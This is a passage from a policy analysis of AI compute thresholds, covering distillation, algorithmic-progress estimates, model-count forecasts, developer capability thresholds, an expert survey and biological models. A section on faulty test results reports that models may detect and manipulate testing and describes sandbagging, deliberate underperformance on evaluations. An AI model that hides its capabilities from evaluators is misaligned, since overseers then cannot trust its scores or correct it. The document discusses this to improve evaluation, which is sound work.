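Distillation can save even more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, and the EU also leaves out the larger model's. So a company could use 10^26 operations to train a large model, then distil it into one that used 3 × 10^24, and the second model would fall below every general threshold in force for frontier models. Frontier models may not compress as well as a small 2019 language model did, though.

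As Epoch AI also explains, distillation gives a small model abilities that a larger model already has, but it doesn't produce abilities that no model has yet. Someone has to train the larger model first. If that model crosses the threshold and evaluators examine it properly, they learn about the danger before the copies appear. A compute threshold is therefore more useful for detecting when a dangerous capability first appears than for tracking its later spread.

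Inference compute is different because it needs no further training. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it make many attempts and keep the best. None of the regimes Ansari reviews imposes duties based on inference compute. He suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations might require only 10^24 if the model uses more compute at inference, but he gives no measurement to support that. Epoch AI's survey of the research includes a smaller estimate, that early reasoning models gained roughly a factor of ten in training efficiency on hard science and mathematics questions.

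Repeated attempts at a task use very little compute compared with a training run. A model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10^11 operations for each token it produces. A thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take 10^18 operations, a ten-millionth of the EU's threshold. The Nvidia A100 chip from the earlier example could do that in under an hour at full speed. Extra attempts help most when the user can easily tell success from failure, such as by testing whether code breaks into a test machine, and less when checking each answer takes a month in a laboratory.

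Ansari also rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already use, but none of the twenty was adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for initial screening, which is close to Heim and Koessler's position.

### How quickly a fixed number loses its meaning

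Even if nobody tried to avoid a threshold, better methods would keep reducing the compute needed to reach any given capability. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the amount needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a capability of concern needs 10^26 operations today, then after t months it needs:

10^26 × 2^(−t/8)

That figure falls to 10^25 when 2^(t/8) = 10, so t = 8 × log₂10 ≈ 8 × 3.32, or about 27 months.

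President Biden signed his executive order, with its threshold of 10^26 operations, at the end of October 2023. California's SB 53 took effect 26 months later with the same threshold. At the 2024 rate, capabilities that required 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order required only about 10^25 by the time SB 53 took effect. To cover the same capabilities, California would have needed to lower its threshold to roughly the EU's 10^25.

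The rate is very uncertain. Ho's team used models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, so the estimate leaves out reasoning models and most of what developers now do after pre-training. It also assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make progress up to nine times slower. The 95% confidence interval, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in nearly six years at the slowest rate in that range, and in less than seven months at the fastest.

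Most later estimates are higher. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a tenfold fall takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(g) months.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) is the main exception, because it starts from the cost of running models at a given level of benchmark performance. It restricts the data to open models, divides out the effect of cheaper hardware, and estimates a gain of about threefold a year. However, the cost of running a model doesn't have to fall at the same rate as the compute needed to train one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

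*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single capability scale and uses it to estimate how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. Its main statistical method gives about sixfold a year. Direct comparisons of individual models gave estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median around 10, and the researchers called that method quite unreliable.

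The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. It distinguishes how fast better methods advance the best models from catch-up, which is how soon somebody can match an existing capability with less compute. People often conflate the two, but catch-up can be faster, partly because followers can distil the leaders' models. Catch-up is the relevant rate for a threshold meant to cover a fixed level of danger.

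*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. It takes a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and for each score fits a line through the models that set successive records for reaching it with the least compute. The median line showed a 16-fold fall per year and a weighted average gave 57-fold, but individual results ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some lines were fitted to only two or three models. The paper also records a critic's objection that the results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which had used a lot of compute for what they could do. Without those two models, the weighted average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic conceded the point but still doubted the method, because newer models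 may be tuned to the benchmarks and reasoning models shift some of their compute from training to inference. Even so, the critic's own forecast for the following year implied a nearly 13-fold fall.

Ho estimated about threefold in 2024 and now guesses tenfold for all training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Tenfold seems a sensible working figure, as long as it is treated as a guess.

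| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 | What 10^26 becomes after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), pre-training only | 2.8-fold | 27 months | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| *The Price of Progress*, from the cost of running open models | 3-fold | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
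| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10-fold | 12 months | 1 × 10^24 |
| MIRI, median catch-up rate | 16-fold | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 57-fold | 7 months | 3.1 × 10^22 |

Who can reach a dangerous capability depends partly on how fast the compute needed for it falls. Even if chips got no cheaper, matching a $70 million run of 10^26 operations from 2024 would cost about $9 million two years later at the 2024 rate, and about $700,000 if the compute needed fell tenfold a year. A start-up could raise either sum, but a small group with no investors could plausibly afford only the $700,000.

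A constant rate of algorithmic progress is a simplification. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho's team estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed important innovations of those years from small models to see how much each had contributed. The innovations they tested explained less than a factor of ten, and they estimated that the others added less than another factor of ten. Most of the remaining gain seems to come from innovations that help large models more than small ones. The paper attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the switch from an older network design to the transformer and a better balance between parameters and data.

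If this is right, a threshold of 10^26 goes out of date faster than one of 10^23, and people with little compute benefit less from better algorithms than the table implies. But the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and Epoch AI points out that the team extrapolated its results for larger models across five orders of magnitude. The team also didn't test improvements in data or later training, which may account for most recent gains.

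The effect of scale doesn't necessarily explain away the higher rates either. People in the industry talk about tenfold yearly gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies get this figure by working out how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. Compute doesn't grow enough in a single year to distort the answer much.

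There are also signs that progress was faster in 2026 than in the years behind these estimates. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that since about February 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling roughly seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. Loss falls when a company uses more compute as well as when it finds better methods, so this figure doesn't measure efficiency alone. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that fixing the problem let it apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused compute all at once. If so, this was a one-time jump, and there is no reason to expect the new pace to last. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing how much compute it used to train each model.

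### How many models will cross the lines

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, but companies also have more compute, so the number of models above any fixed compute threshold should grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses a three-step method to forecast this growth.

1. They projected the total compute available for AI. One analysis had it growing 3.4-fold a year, and historical data on model training suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the first three times as much weight, which produced 4.1-fold.
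2. They assumed that companies would use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models, experiments and other work.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch AI's data on 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. They then drew models at random for each size range until they had used up its share, and repeated the exercise under varying assumptions.

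In April 2025, Kumar and Manning published a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 operations, the median was 81, with an interval of 45 to 148. At the time, about 30 public models were above the lower threshold and two were above the higher one. They expected the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year.

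The number of models the law will cover may differ from these figures. Some of the models will never reach the European market, and others may be image or video generators that the AI Act treats differently. The figures could also be too low, because the forecast leaves out modified models and Epoch AI's data omits models that few people noticed.

The forecast is hard to check. The count of 33 models above 10^25 in June 2025 is too close to the starting point to be much of a test. To reach 165 by the end of 2028, developers would have to add an average of about 38 a year after that, and to reach 81 above the higher threshold, more than 20 a year. Any newer count would also depend on outside estimates of compute, because leading companies keep the real figures secret, though one made an exception in December 2026.

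### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, some with considerably fewer (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The models below that level included some that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude took, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms.

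According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), McCandlish clarified in a follow-up that the figure includes reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training as well as pre-training. This makes it comparable to California's total.

He didn't say which models were below 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that they include several versions of Opus, while the larger Mythos and Fable models probably used more. If so, a threshold of 10^26 would still cover Anthropic's strongest models. Nesov had previously estimated about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, which is at least three times too high if his new guess is right. Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can verify compute assumes those outsiders can see records of chip use. Someone estimating from prices and public hints, as Nesov was, can easily put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

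The disclosure is hard to reconcile with the growth people expected in 2024. Heim and Koessler reported that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. If leading models had kept that pace from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 operations in March 2023, they would have reached about 1.3 × 10^27 by March 2026. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, which is less than a tenth of that projection.

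It also suggests that Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^26 may be too high. Anthropic is one of the few companies best able to exceed 10^26, and it mostly didn't. Their method assumes individual models grow in proportion to a company's compute, but companies can instead use extra compute to run their models, conduct experiments or train more small models. However, one developer is weak evidence, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so others may well have exceeded 10^26 more often.

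Under California's SB 53, a company with one model trained on more than 10^26 operations counts as a frontier developer. But the law doesn't require it to publish a transparency report on a model below that threshold, even if that model is the best in the world at something dangerous.

McCandlish similarly said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss quite capable models, and that regulators should also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, IT之家 reports. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June, a proposal that other companies dispute. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of them, which makes the recommendation more credible.

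### Too low and too high at once

Llama 3.1 405B, the Llama model from the earlier examples, was released in July 2024 after 3.8 × 10^25 operations of training. It scored between 25 and 30 on the index that MIRI's author used. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, scored 65.9, although Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^24 operations, a tenth as many as Llama's.

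The EU's threshold of 10^25 falls between the two, so the EU presumes a systemic risk only from the weaker model. No single threshold could leave out the Llama model and include the DeepSeek model, because the Commission would have to raise the number to at least 4 × 10^25 for the first and lower it to less than 3.8 × 10^24 for the second. The index measures general ability, not danger, and DeepSeek's model may gain some of its score from longer reasoning, but a gap of more than 35 points is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

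A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time for two reasons. Companies have more compute each year, so more models exceed the threshold, including many that are ordinary by the standards of the day. Meanwhile, better methods make dangerous capabilities achievable with smaller training runs. A regulator would have to keep raising the threshold to concentrate on the most advanced models, but keep lowering it to cover every model above a given level of danger.

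Heim and Koessler would lower a threshold as algorithms improve, and raise it if the models it covers turn out to pose little risk or if it starts to burden companies with few resources. They add that the right level depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with an attack, neither of which is related to training compute. In 2024, Transformer mentioned the choice between raising and lowering the threshold but deliberately left it open.

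A threshold that moves with the largest training run would solve only the first problem. Kumar and Manning calculated that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would suit a regulator with a small staff. But if the largest run grows fourfold a year, so does the threshold, while Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold a year. The range of training compute in which a model could be dangerous but fall below the threshold would then widen by a factor of 40 every year. If the compute needed fell at the slower rate from 2024, the range would still widen by a factor of 11.

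## How is a capability of concern turned into a threshold?

A regulator has to know which models are dangerous before judging whether 10^25 or 10^26 operations is the better threshold. Experts identify these models by choosing a harm, identifying the capability that would help cause it, and testing models for that capability. The regulator can then ask how much compute the dangerous models took to train.

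### From a harm to a test

The method has seven steps, illustrated here with an invented case in which a criminal gang wants to shut down a regional electricity company and demand a ransom.

Someone must first decide which harms deserve a threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), developers look for severe harms that a frontier model makes more likely than existing tools do, that could come about by a credible route, and that might happen too fast to stop or undo. Definitions of severe harm differ. Britain's National Risk Register treats an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage, whereas California's SB 53 starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic" for something worse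 than either, such as a threat to human existence, and the company deals with California's definition in a separate document. Choosing the harm is a judgement about values, so it belongs to legislators and regulators. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to be clear about the outcome they want before designing a threshold. In the example, the regulator picks an attack that does more than $1 billion of damage.

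The next step is to write a scenario that specifies who the attackers are, what skills and money they have, and which other tools they could use. Analysts can start from the disaster and work back to what a model might contribute, or start from what models can do and work forward. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both. The people who know most about real attackers tend to work for police forces and intelligence agencies, so a national AI safety institute is well placed to lead this step, with independent specialists challenging its assumptions. For example, the scenario might involve a gang with five competent hackers, $200,000 and nobody who understands power grid control systems.

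A model matters most at the stage where the attackers would otherwise fail. Say the attack has four stages, and experts put the gang's chances of getting through them without a model at 80%, 70%, 5% and 60%. If the stages are independent, the chance of getting through all four is:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.6 ≈ 0.017, or 1.7%

A model that made the first stage certain to succeed would raise the overall chance of success only to 2.1%, while one that raised the third stage from 5% to 50% would raise it to nearly 17%. Tests should therefore focus on the third stage, in which the gang has to take over unfamiliar control systems. Engineers who run such systems and investigators who have studied real attacks are better placed than AI developers to make these estimates. The obstacle is often a shortage of experts. Anthropic based its current threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons on such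 a shortage, because a weapons programme without AI help would have to recruit from only a few hundred or so specialists.

Somebody then has to state the capability in terms a tester can use. A good statement specifies the user, the task and how much help is too much, for example "enables a competent hacker with no industrial experience to take over a typical grid control system within a month". Meta's example of "PhD level proficiency in biology" doesn't specify a task, so two evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model has it. A statement can also be too precise, because attackers may find a route it doesn't cover. The institute and the developers should probably write the statement together, since the institute knows the scenario and the developers know what they can measure.

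Evaluators can begin with tests that take little effort, such as basic questions about grid control systems. If a model can't answer them, nobody needs to build a simulated power company to test it on. If it can, evaluators might next run that simulation, and then an experiment comparing hackers who have the model with hackers who have only ordinary tools. Independent researchers or the institute should design the tests, because a developer that designs its own can choose ones its model will fail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that outside auditors define their own measures instead of validating the company's, and protect them against gaming. The developer still has to help run the tests, since it knows best how to get strong performance out of its model.

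A pass mark turns the score into a decision, and a margin allows for what the test might have missed. If experts think the capability is present once 30% of the hackers succeed with the model's help, the regulator might act at 15%, because real criminals may be more persistent than the volunteers and the developer will keep improving the model. Experts can estimate the possible error, but the regulator has to decide how cautious to be.

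Most developers don't commit to a pass mark in their policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* names xAI and Magic as exceptions that rely heavily on benchmark scores. Anthropic's first policy included fixed tests and a sixfold buffer in scale between its current models and a threshold. The company dropped both in October 2024, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often and that the science was too immature to justify a precise buffer. Instead, it began to argue case by case that each model was far enough from the threshold. This avoids relying on an outdated test, but outsiders have less to hold the company to. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

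The last step is to attach a duty to crossing the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum finds that companies typically use two thresholds in sequence. A model that crosses the first could enable extreme harm if released without further safeguards, so the company assesses it more closely and strengthens its protections. The company uses the second to decide whether the model, with those protections in place, is safe enough to release or train further. It makes sense for the developer to propose safeguards for its own model, but the regulator should set the standard and somebody independent should check that the safeguards meet it.

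### Outcomes, capabilities and risk estimates

A regulator could express the danger from the gang as any of three thresholds:

- A risk threshold, in the form that Koessler and colleagues suggest: the model must not raise the yearly probability of a billion-dollar attack by cybercriminals by more than, say, one percentage point.
- An outcome-based threshold: the model must not enable criminals to carry out such an attack if they couldn't have done so with other tools.
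- A capability threshold: the developer must add safeguards if the model can get a competent hacker through the third stage.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled, although risk is hard to estimate. In its February 2025 brief on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds an effective compromise, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely linked to it than compute is. The Forum also describes outcome-based thresholds as a promising compromise, because developers can test models against fixed scenarios without restricting useful capabilities.

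A change in circumstances can move a model below one of the three thresholds but not another. If electricity companies replace their vulnerable control systems, the risk falls and a model may drop back below the risk threshold, but it stays above the capability threshold until somebody rewrites that threshold. If a rival company releases an equally capable model without safeguards, the gang can use that one, so the first company's model no longer enables anything new. It then falls below the outcome-based threshold, although it is just as capable as before.

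Comparing each new model with whatever else is available can let risk build up unnoticed, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose ten models come out in turn and each makes an attack 5% more likely than it was just before. None looks alarming by itself, but 1.05^10 is about 1.63, so together they make an attack about 63% more likely. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, prevents this. The Forum objects that a developer holding itself to a fixed baseline could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards. This objection is a good one when a company adopts the baseline alone, but much weaker when a regulator imposes it on every company.

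A capability threshold with a fixed baseline seems the best of these options for triggering safeguards. Evaluators can test for it without estimating how many gangs exist, and a careless competitor can't loosen it. But the regulator should keep the scenario on file with the threshold, so later reviewers can tell when it no longer makes sense.

### How developers word the same threshold

METR counted nine developers with capability thresholds in their safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Thresholds for the same danger can differ widely, as they do for automated AI research. The worry is that models that can do AI research will speed up progress, including towards every other dangerous capability.

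Anthropic considers its threshold met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has at least doubled in speed, automation is a plausible main cause, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. Anthropic uses "doubled" to mean two years of progress in one year. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of nine each year, doubling the speed would make it grow by a factor of 81 rather than 18.

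OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open unprecedented ones. For AI self-improvement, a model reaches High if it has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer", according to the definition quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Crossing this High threshold triggers security controls. OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical when AI Lab Watch was writing.

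Giving every researcher one good engineer takes much less capability than replacing the whole research staff, so a model could cross OpenAI's High threshold and remain well below Anthropic's. OpenAI's threshold is also easier to test in principle, because researchers could work with the model for some weeks and with a human engineer for others. The second part of Anthropic's threshold depends on the pace of progress across many models, so testing one model can't measure it, and a company may only be confident of a doubling once it is well under way. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and again in July 2026, and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version excludes cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays level because something else is slowing it down.

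Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". According to the Frontier Model Forum, Google wrote in its early 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The framework also allowed Google to lower security levels for a model if other models at least as capable were widely available and had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks.

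The other two companies also have escape clauses. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model without comparable ones, provided it says so publicly, confirms that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it doesn't promise to do alone. It commits to delaying a highly capable model only if it is clearly in the lead or all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, though it may choose to pause in other cases. All three companies therefore control their own thresholds, but the duties attached to them depend partly on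 what their rivals do. A regulator can remove that dependence by imposing the same duties on every company.

### What experts think of thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford University, provides the most detailed evidence on expert opinion. The researchers invited 379 people, 268 of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any statement. Only about 115 answered the last questions. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

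| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Some thresholds should be defined by training compute | 0.28 |
| Compute thresholds should identify models for closer scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Capability thresholds should indicate when a model needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| Threat models should inform capability thresholds | 1.05 |
| Developers should pause if they cross a capability threshold and lack adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
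| Developers should pause if they cross a red line | 1.27 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |

In this survey, a red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards the developer adds. Schuett and colleagues give examples from a 2024 statement by Western and Chinese scientists, including that no AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Somebody would still have to work out what "substantially" means, using the same steps as for any capability threshold. Experts supported red lines almost as strongly (1.01) as capability thresholds (1.13).

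The experts in the survey disagreed most about the statement that some thresholds should use training compute. Private-sector participants leaned slightly against using compute to select models for scrutiny (−0.17), while the others were in favour (0.79). Only about 25 participants worked in the private sector, so the exact gap is uncertain. Private-sector participants were also less worried about the limitations of evaluations (0.67, compared with 1.46 for the others).

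The experts were neutral (−0.03) on having governments set the outer bounds and companies set the individual thresholds. SB 53 leaves companies even more freedom than that.

Schuett and colleagues warn that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because they never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool. Participants also answered before most of the evidence on reinforcement learning and algorithmic efficiency was available, which might have made them more sceptical of compute. I trust the survey more on who should set thresholds than on how to measure them, since new models don't affect the conflict of interest that participants were most worried about.

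### From a capability threshold to a compute threshold

Once evaluators have tested enough models for a capability, they can work out how well a given compute threshold would have picked out the dangerous ones. In an invented example, an institute tests twelve models, and five cross the capability threshold. Those five used 8 × 10^24, 3 × 10^25, 9 × 10^25, 2 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 operations of training compute. The other seven used 2 × 10^24, 6 × 10^24, 1.5 × 10^25, 4 × 10^25, 6 × 10^25, 1.2 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26.

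| Compute threshold | Dangerous models caught (of 5) | Harmless models flagged (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^24 | 5 | 5 |
| 10^25 | 4 | 5 |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 × 10^25 | 3 | 2 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 × 10^26 | 1 | 0 |

California's threshold of 10^26 would cover two of the five dangerous models and two harmless ones. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would cover four dangerous models and five harmless ones. Neither is a good choice on this data, because lowering California's to 7 × 10^25 or the EU's to 7 × 10^24 would cover one more dangerous model and no additional harmless ones.

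Which threshold is best depends on how bad each error is. Let a missed dangerous model be L times as costly as a needless evaluation. The total cost is then:

L × (dangerous models missed) + (harmless models flagged)

The penalty is 5 at a threshold of 7 × 10^24 and 2L + 2 at 7 × 10^25. Whenever L is more than 1.5, the lower threshold has the lowest penalty of any in the table. Missing a model that could help black out a region is surely more than 1.5 times as bad as wasting an evaluation, so the lower threshold is the better choice.

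The twelve models are a misleading basis for choosing a very low threshold, because an institute with few staff tests the models it already suspects. The sample leaves out many small models that nobody thought worth testing, and a lower threshold would cover some of them too. Before choosing a threshold, the regulator should count all the models released at each level of compute, not only those it has tested.

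The threshold also has to last until the next review. If the compute that a dangerous model needs falls by a factor of g each year and the next review is t years away, the regulator should set:

today's threshold ÷ g^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, which Epoch AI considers most likely, a threshold of 7 × 10^24 that has to last a year must be lowered to 7 × 10^23. All twelve models exceed that, so the threshold no longer distinguishes between them. At the slower rate from 2024, about 2.8-fold a year, the threshold becomes 2.5 × 10^24 and flags six of the seven harmless models. Regulators can get nearly the same effect by reviewing the threshold after six months instead of a year, because even at the tenfold rate it then only has to fall to about 2.2 × 10^24.

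Twelve models are also too few for much confidence. If a threshold catches four dangerous models out of five, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 28% to over 99%. To be 95% confident that a threshold catches more than nine in ten, an institute would need to see it catch 29 dangerous models in a row. Few domains will have that many for years, and models from the same company share methods and data, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent models. A regulator could use a calculation like this to check a threshold chosen for other reasons, and repeat it as it gets data on more models.

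### When the test results are wrong

So far the example assumes that the institute sorted the twelve models correctly. Suppose it made one mistake, and the model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations was actually dangerous. To catch every dangerous model, the regulator would have to lower the threshold from 7 × 10^24 to below 2 × 10^24, which would flag every model in the sample.

Such a mistake is easy to make, because a test shows only what a model did under the conditions the testers tried. In its public record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. These included chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and best-of-N, in which it makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best. Anthropic thought the risk of having seriously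 underestimated its models was low, but leaving out best-of-N can greatly change a test's result. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, a test with one attempt will usually record a failure, while an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). Anthropic has since required its testers to match the effort it expects from real adversaries. To do that, testers need to know how those adversaries work, which is another reason to involve people who investigate them.

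Stronger models pass so many tests that evaluators can no longer show a capability is absent. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published in August, said that the company could not rule out Critical cyberattack capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A regulator calibrating a compute threshold would have to count such a model as dangerous or leave it out, and with so few models the choice could change the threshold.

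Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will always be able to make a strong safety case, partly because models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". In 2025, OpenAI made sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, one of its research categories. Unlike the other errors, this one probably gets worse as models improve, because more capable models may be better at telling a test from real work. The most dangerous models could therefore have the most misleading scores. A wider margin wouldn't help much, since a model that recognises a test could score well below any pass mark. Evaluators would also need evidence from outside the test, such as records of what the model does in ordinary use.

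## Do biological and chemical risks need thresholds of their own?

Biology is the only domain for which a government has set a separate compute threshold. President Biden's executive order set it at 10^23 operations. The rule lasted less than 15 months, but a few models crossed the threshold in or around that time. Researchers have since catalogued more than a thousand biological tools and rated some of them for risk. Their work suggests that biology needs its own thresholds, but that compute is a poor basis for them.

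### Two kinds of model

A general large language model (LLM) can explain methods, find mistakes in a plan and answer follow-up questions, so the worry is that it could supply expertise to somebody who lacks it. A biological design model learns from sequences, the strings of letters that represent DNA and proteins, and it predicts what a sequence will do or proposes a new one. It can't tutor a beginner, and it is mostly useful to people who already know what to do with its output. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, calls these design tools "a different threat surface to LLMs".

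Language models and design models also need different safeguards. Developers can train a language model to refuse dangerous requests. A design model takes in and returns only sequences, so it has no information about the user's intent and cannot refuse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that outside controls, such as limits on who can use the model, must provide most of the protection.

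A compute figure of 10^23 means something different for each. For a language model it is small, and the European Commission uses it only as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. For a protein model it was close to a record when Biden signed the order. The largest at the time was xTrimoPGLM-100B, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, with 100 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens:

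6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* gives the same figure for the largest protein model at the time and notes that this is roughly the scale of GPT-3, a language model released three years earlier.

### What crossed the line

In early 2024, Epoch AI had data on nearly a hundred biological sequence models. Only xTrimoPGLM had used more than 10^23 operations in training, although more than a dozen others were within a factor of ten. Two well-known models have exceeded that level since. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, reported about 1.1 × 10^24 operations for the largest version of ESM3, a protein model. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which by the usual formula comes to about 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

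| Model | Date | Training compute | Status of Biden's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Training ended June 2023 | 6 × 10^23 | Not yet signed |
| ESM3, largest version | June 2024 | 1.1 × 10^24 | In force |
| Evo 2, largest version | February 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | Revoked a month earlier |

Of these three, then, only ESM3 came out while the rule applied.

Nobody appears to have published a test showing that any of the three models is dangerous, and their size may have been a misleading sign of risk. Epoch AI notes that the developers of Evo 2 removed certain viral and other pathogen sequences from its training data, as EvolutionaryScale did for the version of ESM3 that anyone can download. Evo 2 used more compute than the other two, but it may well contain less information about human viruses than a far smaller model trained on those sequences.

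The order also had a gap, which Epoch AI spotted within months. Its biological threshold covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. Meta's Galactica, a language model for science, used more than 10^23 operations and was trained partly on protein databases, but most of its training data was ordinary text, so the threshold probably didn't apply. A much bigger model could have avoided it in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that public databases hold about 7 billion protein sequences and that a model trained with 10^25 operations typically sees around 10 trillion tokens. If the average protein is 300 letters long and each letter is a token, those sequences come to about 2 trillion tokens, a fifth of the total. A company could therefore have trained a model on all of them without reporting it, as long as the training used fewer than 10^26 operations.

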